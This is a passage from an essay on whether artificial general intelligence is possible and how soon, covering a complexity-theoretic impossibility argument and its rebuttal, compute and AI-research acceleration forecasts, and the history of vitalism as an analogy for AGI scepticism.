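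Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set a low bar. They reason that if even this is intractable, building a real human-like AI from messy data must be harder still.

Ingenia certainly can't test every possible pattern of behaviour. Suppose the only behaviours are "yes" and "no". If situations are 3 bits long, there are 2³ = 8 of them, and a complete pattern gives an answer for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 patterns. The numbers then grow very quickly:

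| Length of situation in bits | Possible situations | Possible patterns of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| 280 | about 2 × 10⁸⁴ | a number with about 6 × 10⁸³ digits |

A sentence of 40 characters, at 7 bits each, already takes 280 bits. Ingenia can't collect an example for every string of that length.

The limit on program length makes the search smaller, but the number of programs still doubles with each extra bit. The main constraint is computation, more than the number of examples. If a perfect program of at most 1,000 bits exists, a standard result in learning theory implies that about 7,000 random examples are enough. Any program within that length that fits them all will very probably be right at least 90% of the time. The difficulty is finding one among some 10³⁰¹ candidates. A clever method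 might still find one quickly, so the number of candidates alone doesn't prove that the search is infeasible. The theorem concerns whether any method can always find one quickly.

### How the proof works

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of random n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some efficient program of length at most k gets every label right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, despite the large gap between them.

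Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run Ingenia's method and score the resulting program on fresh examples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If it doesn't, answer "chance".

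When a perfect program exists, each run has a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats guessing, so enough runs will almost certainly find one. When no program beats guessing, the runs can't find one. Scoring is quick, since a few hundred thousand fresh examples are plenty to detect a margin of 1%. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Because that problem is NP-hard, Ingenia's method can't exist.

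The last step requires a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because the procedure uses random samples and can occasionally be wrong. The assumption is that no fast method solves every problem in NP, even if it can make random choices and rare errors. Most computer scientists believe this too. Under this assumption, van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method solves AI-by-Learning *for every distribution D*.

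### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that those last words are the problem. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution whose samples a fast program could generate. A method that learns human behaviour might be useless on the strings in step 2, which have no special connection to people, and in that case the contradiction would not arise.

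Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics would be the same if "AGI" were replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, though computers have done so since 2012. It would also show that no computer can feasibly learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a trivial task.

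This objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, but their proof also makes the task harder by requiring a single method to work for every distribution. Researchers have known since the 1980s that some simple rules are infeasible to learn from examples. For instance, if the labels come from a good cipher with a secret key, learning the rule amounts to breaking the cipher.

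Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that a person with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including a cipher, so human behaviour includes the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy answers that people may in practice only carry out procedures that somebody has written down, and those instructions could be in the training data. Learning also gets easier if the data include the working as well as the answer. If the data leave out the secret key, the program will fail, but so would a person without the key, and an AGI doesn't have to do what no human can.

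### Structure and built-in bias

Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning system can exploit this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others.

A learner needs a bias toward some patterns over others to predict answers it hasn't seen. If Ingenia has seen the right answer to 1,000 of the 1,024 10-bit situations in the table, each of the other 24 could still have either answer, so 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, patterns fit the data. Averaged over all of these patterns, no method of predicting the missing answers beats guessing.

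Now suppose the correct answer always copies one particular bit of the situation, or always reverses it. Even with 280-bit situations, there are only 560 such rules. Each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so 15 examples will almost always identify the right one. There are still as many conceivable patterns as before, but a learner that tries the simple rules first doesn't have to search through them all.

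Real learning systems have biases of this sort. The networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so they don't have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each part of it. Poggio Lab at MIT suggests that such biases work because the useful patterns in vision, language and physics consist of a small number of reusable parts, combined in layers. This could be a law of intelligence, but so far it is a conjecture.

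Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved it impossible to find the right biases for AGI. He allows that nobody may ever find them, and he doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. According to a report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a lecture by van Rooij, learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This account of the theorem allows for Guerzhoy's point, because an inductive bias is an additional assumption. Choosing neural networks isn't a strong enough assumption by itself, since the theorem covers them, but a bias can also favour some networks over others.

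### Hard in the worst case, solved every day

A proof of NP-hardness is about the worst case. It means any fast method will fail on some inputs, but those may not be inputs anyone cares about.

SAT shows how large the difference can be. Chip designers describe a circuit and a possible fault as a list of conditions, and ask whether any combination of signals would produce the fault. These lists can involve millions of signals, far too many to try every combination, yet programs called SAT solvers often find the answer in minutes or hours.

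Solvers can do this because one choice usually settles many others. Suppose three switches must satisfy the conditions "1 is on or 2 is on", "1 is off or 3 is on" and "2 is off or 3 is off". If the solver turns switch 1 on, the second condition forces 3 on, and the third then forces 2 off. If a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. In a real circuit, where most parts connect to only a few others, this can eliminate enormous numbers of settings at once.

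The same programs can still fail on formulas of a few hundred switches that were constructed to be difficult. When every condition involves only two switches, as in the example, a fast method is guaranteed to work. Guerzhoy compares van Rooij and colleagues to someone who declares a particular SAT problem intractable because SAT in general is NP-hard, without checking what kind of problem it is. To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, which would require a mathematical description of human behaviour that nobody has.

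### What the theorem would rule out

If human behaviour turned out to be as hard to learn as the worst distributions, no fast method could learn from examples to imitate people even slightly better than chance across situations of growing complexity. Van Rooij and colleagues extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't avoid the problem, because putting the pieces together would then be intractable.

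But their low bar now counts against them, because language models already predict the next word of human writing far more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that apparent successes collapse under rigorous testing, and that AI systems will remain wrong in "exponentially many situations". That phrase is less damning than it sounds, because a program that was right 99.9% of the time on 280-bit situations would still be wrong in about 2²⁷⁰ of them.

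NP-hardness also doesn't establish the input size at which a problem becomes impractical to solve. A method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential, but at n = 20,000 it needs only about a million steps. So even a sound version of the theorem would need another argument to support a forecast about the next few decades.

The theorem would also leave other routes to AGI open, because it concerns programs that learn to act like people from samples of human behaviour. A system can also learn by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check, and it may solve them in ways no person would. Such a system could do the full range of human mental work without being human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they deny that AGI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it is. However, forecasters need only good evidence, not proof, to call AGI likely.

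The disagreement has not narrowed since. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. In June of that year, van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, but they did not address Guerzhoy's objection there.

Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). A physical process on Earth has already produced beings with human-level language, so if producing such beings is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Evolution had no samples of human behaviour to learn from, so this is not a counterexample to the theorem. It does count against the broader claim, in the summary of the 2024 paper, that *creating* systems with human-level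 cognition is intractable. Children are a closer comparison because they learn to talk in a few years, largely from what other people say and do. But they start with a brain that evolution has shaped for the job, which gives them a very good inductive bias.

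## The case that AGI is physically possible and may be near

Guerzhoy's point about evolution is a version of the existence proof. People who expect AGI soon usually begin with that proof, then argue that computing power and algorithms are improving so fast that machines will catch up with humans within years. The existence proof is very hard to dispute, but the claim about timing depends on several trends continuing and, increasingly, on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

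### The existence proof

The argument is short:

1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. Brains consist of ordinary matter and follow the laws of physics.
3. So the laws of physics allow a physical object to have general intelligence.

Someone who believes in an immaterial soul can reject premise 2, but most sceptics in this debate accept it. Goldfeder and colleagues would reject premise 1, because they think human intelligence is narrow. Their objection makes little difference here, since AGI only has to do the mental work that humans do.

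The argument shows a little more than that AGI is physically possible. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking can't require more matter or power than that. Brains also evolved without anyone having a theory of how they work, which counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that engineers would need an adequate model of human intelligence before they could build AGI.

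But brains consist of living cells, so the argument doesn't show that silicon chips are good enough. That conclusion also requires something like Carlsmith's view that a machine can leave out most of a cell's biology as long as it gets the signals right. The argument also doesn't show how much AGI would cost or when it could be built. The sun shows that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, and physicists have understood how since the late 1930s, but nobody sells electricity from a fusion power station.

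Yudkowsky and Soares think physics allows minds far beyond the human level. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book, they compare the speed of transistors and neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose that reproducing one firing takes 1,000 switches in a row. At a billion switches a second, a machine could still reproduce

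10⁹ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁶ firings a second,

which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate. They acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for how many transistors it takes to work out whether a neuron will fire.

This comparison is only about speed. It leaves out the time signals take to travel between transistors, which is the problem Dettmers cares about most, and it also leaves out energy. If one brain's worth of computing takes 1 kilowatt at normal speed, running it 10,000 times faster takes about 10 megawatts.

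### From possible to soon

Carlsmith's central estimate is that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is roughly the peak speed of one H100 chip. If he is right, developers already have enough hardware. The largest training runs probably already use more than a thousand times as much computation as Davidson and colleagues estimate for a person's lifetime of learning. An optimist can argue that only the software is missing, and that software improves quickly. A sceptic can reply that all this computation has not yet produced a machine that learns as people do, so more of it may not be what is needed.

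Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5× in computation per dollar, 2.5× in spending and 3× in algorithmic efficiency. The first two factors together give 3.75×, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth that researchers have observed in the largest training runs. Ten years at the rounded rate would multiply effective compute by 10¹⁰. Developers could then run ten billion copies of an AI model for every copy they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

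The total depends a great deal on which trends last. The table uses the unrounded rates.

| What stops growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.25 times | about 32 billion times |
| Computation per dollar | 7.5 times | about 560 million times |
| Spending | 4.5 times | about 3.4 million times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3.75 times | about 550,000 times |
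| Spending and computation per dollar | 3 times | about 59,000 times |

Dettmers's claim that chips have stopped improving therefore concerns the factor that contributes least to growth in effective compute. If he were right and the other trends continued, effective compute would still grow more than 500-million-fold in ten years. A halt in spending growth would slow that growth far more. It is also easier to imagine, since multiplying a $1 billion budget by 2.5 every year for a decade would bring it to about $9.5 trillion. The table probably understates the effect of such a halt, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips.

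The calculation suggests that if effective compute can close the gap between today's systems and AGI, developers will soon have a lot more of it. It doesn't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs.

Genewein and colleagues also list seven things that could slow progress or stop it. They wrote the list for the step from AGI to superintelligence, but most of it applies before AGI as well:

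- Good training data may run out, although developers can also train models on simulations and on improved versions of the models' own answers.
- Money, chips and energy may not grow fast enough.
- Large neural networks may turn out to be the wrong method.
- Research may get harder as people use up the easy ideas.
- Models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones.
- Developers may have no good way to grade work that is better than people can judge.
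- Accidents, misuse or a public backlash may lead to a deliberate slowdown.

They don't know which of these would halt progress and which would only slow it. The worry about new concepts seems least relevant to AGI as they define it. They doubt a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could work out general relativity, but the median human couldn't either.

The growing difficulty of research is a more serious problem for anyone who extends a trend. By one estimate, keeping chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A company with an AI that could do research could run 20 times as many copies within hours by reassigning computers, or within weeks by installing new ones. AI could then more than make up for this difficulty, at least where progress doesn't have to wait for slow experiments.

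### AI that speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup. It credited most of the speedup to AI, which Anthropic's researchers still use mainly as an assistant.

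Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's serious warnings about these numbers. METR does not rule out a true pace anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old one, and its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is very uncertain. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress in the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

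Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had objected to the sample size and question framing of a similar staff survey when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports that May. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

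Results from unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was one jump and no lasting acceleration. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could make that argument.

A speed-up of this size would matter a great deal to the growth calculation. Suppose AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and changed nothing else. Two years of improvement would then fit into one, so the yearly factor for algorithms would rise from 3 to 3 × 3 = 9, and effective compute would grow by

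1.5 × 2.5 × 9 ≈ 34 times a year.

### Current forecasts

METR's report changed several forecasts within days. The largest published revision came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo belongs to. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave new dates for two milestones, neither of which is quite AGI. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Such a system would be well beyond AGI in the sense of mental work, so they must think AGI by then is at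 least as likely.

These forecasts depend heavily on AI speeding up AI research. The group relied most on METR's report, and calculates from it that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The same calculation gives 1.24 at the bottom of METR's range (1 + 0.8 × 0.3) and 2.6 at the top (1 + 0.8 × 2). At the low end AI would be a useful tool for researchers, and at the high end it would be on the way to taking over their job.

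The group used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, and some of them don't assume that the speed-up will grow. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Date | Includes further speed-up from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | No |
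| Extend the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | No |
| Use a simple model in which better software alone sets off runaway progress | Some time in 2027 | Yes |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Yes |

The methods that leave out further speed-up give dates about 5 to 16 months later than the full model does. A mistake about the recent past could distort the forecast more, because the straight-line method starts from the recent pace of progress and the method based on staff reports uses the kind of evidence that METR distrusts.

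There are other reasons for caution. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4%, and the group has not settled on why the model was wrong. The group's forecast dates have also moved a lot. At the end of 2025 it pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. As late as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

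Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, connects such revisions to AI speeding up research and possibly creating a runaway loop. The forecast thezvi gives in *Quickly, There’s No Time* is somewhat later. He puts the odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly less than even, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that under exponential growth, a small error in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a long way.

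Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post from before METR's report, uses a definition closer to ordinary AGI, an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The post gives a 25% chance of this by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The forecast relies mainly on the steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. AI speeding up AI research might bring the date forward, but the post treats this as one of its biggest uncertainties, since the effect could stall for lack of computing power or "go vertical". The post also expects a delay between AI being able to do these jobs and actually doing even half of them, with an even chance that it lasts less than ten years.

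Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that most recent forecasts had been too slow, but some researchers still expect AGI much later. One is Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimates of how far chips and training runs can grow and has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland: Erdil thinks benchmark scores are a poorer guide to how close AGI is. Someone with Erdil's view can therefore accept METR's main evidence, that benchmark scores are rising faster, without changing their forecast by much.

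## Vitalism and what its failure shows

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive mean little to someone who thinks no machine could ever be intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such people to the vitalists, who thought life needed a special force. The comparison fits some sceptics much better than others. Textbooks have also simplified the history of vitalism, and the vitalists had better reasons than they usually get credit for.

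### What vitalists believed

In the early eighteenth century the German physician Georg Ernst Stahl attributed the workings of the body to a soul, the *anima*. *On the Mutual Relations of the Vital and Physical Forces*, a nineteenth-century scientific paper, summarizes his view that the anima directed every part of the body from its first formation, repaired injuries and fought disease. In this account, the anima appeared to act with reason and design but had neither, and people were unaware of it.

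Later vitalists, including Jöns Jacob Berzelius, among the leading chemists of his time, usually spoke of a vital force. According to *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry* (Ramberg, 2000), Berzelius wrote in 1837 that this force lay entirely outside the inorganic elements and, unlike gravity, was not one of their properties.

Vitalism was a reasonable guess at the time. Substances from plants and animals decomposed easily, chemists had trouble measuring what was in them, and hardly anyone had made one in a laboratory. A corpse contains the same materials as a living body but soon decays. Nobody knew about genes or could explain how a seed turned into a tree. Physics also offered a precedent. Newton had used gravity to explain the planets' motion without knowing what gravity was, and the naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach cited this in the 1780s to defend his own "formative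 drive".

### Kelvin's exception for living things

Since 2007, Yudkowsky has been quoting Lord Kelvin as an example of the vitalists' mistake. Kelvin, who also doubted that flying machines would work, was a founder of thermodynamics, the science of heat and energy. In 1851 he stated a version of its second law, which says that nobody can get useful work by cooling something below the temperature of everything around it. A ship, for example, can't run its engines on heat drawn from the sea. But Kelvin limited the law to "inanimate material agency", which left out living things.

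At first he doubted that they were an exception. In *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*, from April 1852, he wrote that living matter "probably never" restores wasted energy either. In another paper that year he asked whether animals could set matter in motion by some inherent power. He answered that they could not, and that the energy came from food combining with oxygen. He thought the will only directed the motion of particles in the body, which he believed everyone knew from experience.

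He later went further, calling it conceivable that animals might get useful work from the heat of their surroundings, which his law forbids any engine to do. He added that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range" of any scientific inquiry so far. The passage is from an essay in his 1894 collection and is excerpted on the quotation site Quotewise. In 1897 Max Planck published a version of the second law with no exception for life, as the forum user hyportnex points out in *When was Kelvin's vitalism rejected in physics?*.

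Yudkowsky and Soares also quote Kelvin's remark that the animal body probably "does not act as a thermodynamic engine", as if it were more of the same mysticism. It wasn't. Kelvin meant that muscles don't work like steam engines, which burn fuel to make heat and turn some of the heat into motion. He thought muscles turned chemical energy into motion more directly, probably by electrical means. He was right that they are not heat engines, and the second law shows why. The best possible heat engine has an efficiency of

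1 − T_cold ÷ T_hot,

with temperatures in kelvin. Muscles are about 25% efficient and the body is at about 310 kelvin, so the hot part of such an engine would have to be at 310 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 413 kelvin, or 140°C.

### Driesch's sea urchins

The best evidence for vitalism came from an experiment on embryos. In 1888 the German biologist Wilhelm Roux took two-cell frog embryos and killed one of the cells with a hot needle. The other grew into half an embryo. Roux thought the egg contained a complicated mechanism and that each division shared out its parts, so that a cell ended up with only the parts for its own region of the body.

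Hans Driesch tried something similar in 1891 with sea urchin embryos, separating their first two cells by shaking them in water. He expected each cell to form half a larva, but each grew into a complete larva, smaller than usual. He usually got the same result with four-cell embryos. He also pressed embryos between glass plates, which pushed their nuclei into the wrong places, but the embryos still developed normally when he released them.

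Driesch went on looking for a mechanical explanation for several years. In 1899 he gave up and declared himself a vitalist. His main argument went roughly like this:

1. If development is mechanical, the embryo contains a machine whose arrangement of parts produces the larva.
2. If someone cuts a machine in half, neither half is a complete machine of the same kind.
3. Each half of a sea-urchin embryo produces a complete larva.
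4. So development is not mechanical.

He concluded that something guided development towards the whole animal, and he called it entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle. He thought it had no location and no energy of its own, but could hold chemical processes back or let them proceed.

Premise 2 is true of a clock or a steam engine, but not of a machine in which every part contains the complete instructions and can adjust to its neighbours. In 1969 the biologist Lewis Wolpert showed how simple such a mechanism could be. For example, imagine a row of twelve cells and a chemical whose concentration falls evenly from 1 at the left end to 0 at the right. Each cell turns blue if the concentration is above two thirds, red if it is below one third, and white otherwise, so the row becomes four blue cells, four white and four red. If the row is cut in half before the cells change colour, and the chemical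 settles into a new slope from 1 to 0 across the remaining six cells, the same rule gives two blue, two white and two red, which is the whole pattern at half the size.

Real embryos are far more complicated, but they work on related principles. Almost every cell has a full copy of the animal's DNA, and signals from other cells affect which parts of it the cell uses. Roux got half a frog because he had left the dead cell attached, and the living one developed as though its neighbour were still alive. When later experimenters removed one of the two cells completely, the other could form a whole embryo.

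### How vitalism lost ground

In the usual story, vitalism ended much earlier, in 1828, with a single experiment by Friedrich Wöhler. McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Vital Force* still gives this version, in which the experiment "destroyed the theory".

Wöhler was trying to make ammonium cyanate, a salt. He got white crystals that did not behave like a salt, and he identified them as urea, which chemists had known since 1773 as a component of urine. Both substances have the formula N₂H₄CO. Chemists now call such compounds isomers, meaning different compounds made of the same atoms in the same proportions. He wrote to Berzelius that he could make urea without a kidney, but he was looking for isomers and said nothing directly about the vital force.

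Neither did most of the people who congratulated him. Ramberg went through their reactions and found that they were impressed that a salt had turned into something that was not a salt. Berzelius was delighted with the discovery, yet nine years later he wrote a 26-page introduction to organic chemistry that defended the vital force and did not mention urea. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was a proper organic compound. Wöhler himself pointed out that his ingredients had originally come from organic matter, so a believer in the vital force could say that something organic was still in them.

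The legend arose later, and Ramberg traces it to a history of chemistry by Hermann Kopp in the 1840s and a textbook by Hermann Kolbe in 1854. Bernard Jaffe's popular history of 1931 portrayed Wöhler as a crusader who had repeatedly tried to refute the vital force. Ramberg examined 33 American textbooks from the twentieth century and found that 30 mention the urea experiment. He thinks the story lasted because it gave organic chemists a founding hero and a founding date.

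No single synthesis could have refuted vitalism, because vitalists did not all believe the same thing. Many distinguished an organic substance, such as urea, from an organised body, such as a dog. A chemist could make the substance in a flask without casting doubt on the vital force they thought the body needed. In 1837, for example, Justus von Liebig praised Wöhler's synthesis of urea as one of the discoveries that had begun a new era in science. But Kelvin recalled in 1903, in remarks reproduced by Today in Science History, that he had once asked Liebig whether chemical forces alone made the grass and flowers grow. Liebig said he could no more believe that than believe chemical forces could produce a botany book.

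Some historians give the experiment more weight. Kinne-Saffran and Kinne (1999), in *Vitalism and synthesis of urea*, judge that it weakened vitalism significantly, although they agree that Wöhler was more interested in isomers than in philosophy. Other syntheses followed, including Kolbe's of acetic acid in 1845, and each made a special force look less necessary.

In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner produced more direct evidence against vitalism. Louis Pasteur had argued that yeast turns sugar into alcohol only as part of its life processes. Buchner ground yeast with sand until the cells broke open, squeezed out the juice and filtered it. To preserve the juice for medical research, he added a lot of sugar. The mixture bubbled because the juice was turning the sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide without any living cells. Critics suggested that scraps of living matter had got through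 the filter, but the juice kept fermenting sugar when he added substances that poison living yeast. Biochemists later found that about a dozen enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, carry out the conversion in sequence.

Physiologists were meanwhile comparing the energy animals took in as food with the energy they gave off. In 1894 Max Rubner kept dogs in a calorimeter, a chamber that measures heat, and found that the two matched to within about 1%. This left little room for a vital force that did work of its own. Some vitalists adapted, such as the physicist Oliver Lodge (1905), who argued that life can guide matter without being a form of energy. The mathematician Joseph Boussinesq had already suggested how. A ball balanced exactly on top of a dome can roll off in any direction, and he thought a guiding principle might determine the direction without supplying any energy.

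Biologists found mechanisms that explained more and more of what vitalists had attributed to such guidance, though they never proved that it doesn't exist. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, two strands that each carry the information needed to rebuild the other. By 1966 biologists knew how cells translate that information into proteins. A seed can become a tree because it contains instructions and the machinery to carry them out.

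### Where the vitalists had a point

Many of the vitalists' observations were correct. Driesch's embryos did replace their missing halves, which no machine he knew of could do. To explain this, biologists had to think of living things as carrying information, an idea no one could have got from studying steam engines.

Kelvin's puzzle about energy had a similar outcome. Living things do build up order while everything around them runs down. This doesn't break the second law because they take in food or sunlight and give off heat, so the disorder they add to their surroundings outweighs the order they create.

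In 1903 he also said it was absurd to think that atoms falling together by themselves could make a sprig of moss or a microbe. He was right about pure chance. A small protein is a chain of about 100 units, each of 20 kinds, which allows 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, different chains. Random assembly would almost never produce a particular one. But natural selection, which keeps small improvements and builds on them, is an alternative to both pure chance and a vital principle.

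None of these puzzles required a new force, but each required ideas that scientists of the time did not have or had not fully absorbed. A sceptic about AGI can likewise hold that intelligence is entirely mechanical but that nobody has yet thought of the right mechanism.

### The argument applied to AI

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from vitalism runs roughly as follows:

1. Vitalists did not know how ordinary matter could do what living things do.
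2. They concluded that ordinary matter could not do it.
3. It turned out that it could, so they had mistaken their own ignorance for a fact about life.
4. People who say machines can't be truly intelligent do not know how simple parts could add up to intelligence.
5. So their inability to see how it could happen is not evidence that it can't.

The website of If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with a coin toss. If I toss a coin and hide the result, your uncertainty is a fact about you, not about the coin. The website adds that nobody should expect the parts of an intelligent thing to look impressive, since neither a single transistor nor a single neuron is profound. It also says that doubters keep changing their standard. Ten years ago, some people questioned whether a machine could make art. Now that machines make pictures people like, they ask whether the pictures have soul.

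In 2007 Yudkowsky put more weight on another fault, that a vital force explains nothing because it fits every possible observation. Someone who believed in it could not have used it to predict whether a moving hand gives off heat or absorbs it. The name only made people feel they could stop looking for an explanation. A modern sceptic who says machines lack "real understanding" but cannot name a task they will therefore fail is open to the same criticism.

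The argument is strong against that kind of sceptic, but weaker against someone who gives a specific reason why no machine could do the job. Penrose argues from a theorem, and Roli and colleagues argue from what they think algorithms can and can't discover. They resemble Driesch more than Stahl. Driesch was wrong because premise 2 of his argument was false, and it took biological research to find that out. His case is a reason to suspect that people who say "no machine could do this" have thought of too few kinds of machine, but a critic still has to find the false premise in their argument.

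The argument does not apply to Dettmers or to Stiefel and Coggan, who accept that the brain is a mechanism but doubt that chips can match it without using too much energy or money. Chemistry has plenty of cases where people understand a mechanism but can't afford to copy it. In 1972 Robert Woodward and Albert Eschenmoser completed a synthesis of vitamin B12, after more than a decade of work by about a hundred chemists. The synthesis needed no vital force, but manufacturers still get the vitamin from bacteria because the artificial route is far too long to be worth using.

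Besides vitalism, Yudkowsky and Soares list many other mysteries that turned out to have ordinary explanations, including fire, astronomy and chess-playing, but a list of solved mysteries leaves out the unsolved ones. Even if we accept the list as evidence, it supports only the claim that engineers can "eventually" build an intelligent machine, and Yudkowsky and Soares use that word themselves.

### Whether consciousness is different

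In 1995, Chalmers made the best-known objection to comparing minds with life. He argued that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform the functions of life, such as growth, reproduction and self-repair, and that this doubt was resolved when biologists showed how they did. He thinks consciousness is different because someone could explain every function of the brain, including how it tells colours apart and produces speech about them, and still not explain why any of this comes with experience.

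The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied by imagining a vitalist who argues the same way. This vitalist agrees that science will explain reproduction, growth and healing, but calls those the easy problems and says the hard one is life itself. We would think this person had missed the point, since being alive consists of doing those things. Dennett thought that explaining what consciousness does would likewise explain consciousness, and that the sense of something left over was a mistake. Chalmers answered that the vital force was a hypothesis, which people could drop once they had a better one, whereas experience is one of the things a theory has to explain. Neither has persuaded the other's supporters.

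The philosopher Patricia Churchland objected to Chalmers's sorting of problems into easy and hard ones. She argued that how baffling a problem feels is a fact about us and a poor guide to how hard it will be to solve. A tiny irregularity in Mercury's orbit looked like a minor nuisance, but explaining it required Einstein's theory of gravity. The composition of the stars looked unknowable until physicists learned to determine it from starlight. Her point is a problem for confident forecasters of AGI as well as for Chalmers, because one of the abilities that AI still lacks could be much harder to achieve than it looks.

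However, Chalmers's objection does not undermine the comparison with vitalism for most definitions of AGI. Doing mental work is a function, and Chalmers agrees that the vitalists were wrong about functions. His distinction helps Searle and Seth with AGI only if general intelligence requires consciousness.

### How long it took

If vitalism's failure is a guide to whether machines can think, it should also be some guide to how long finding out might take, and it gives little reason to expect AGI soon.

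| Year | What scientists achieved | Years after Wöhler's urea |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 | Fermentation without living cells | 69 |
| 1932 | The chemical route by which the liver makes urea | 104 |
| 1953 | The structure of DNA | 125 |
| 1966 | The full genetic code | 138 |
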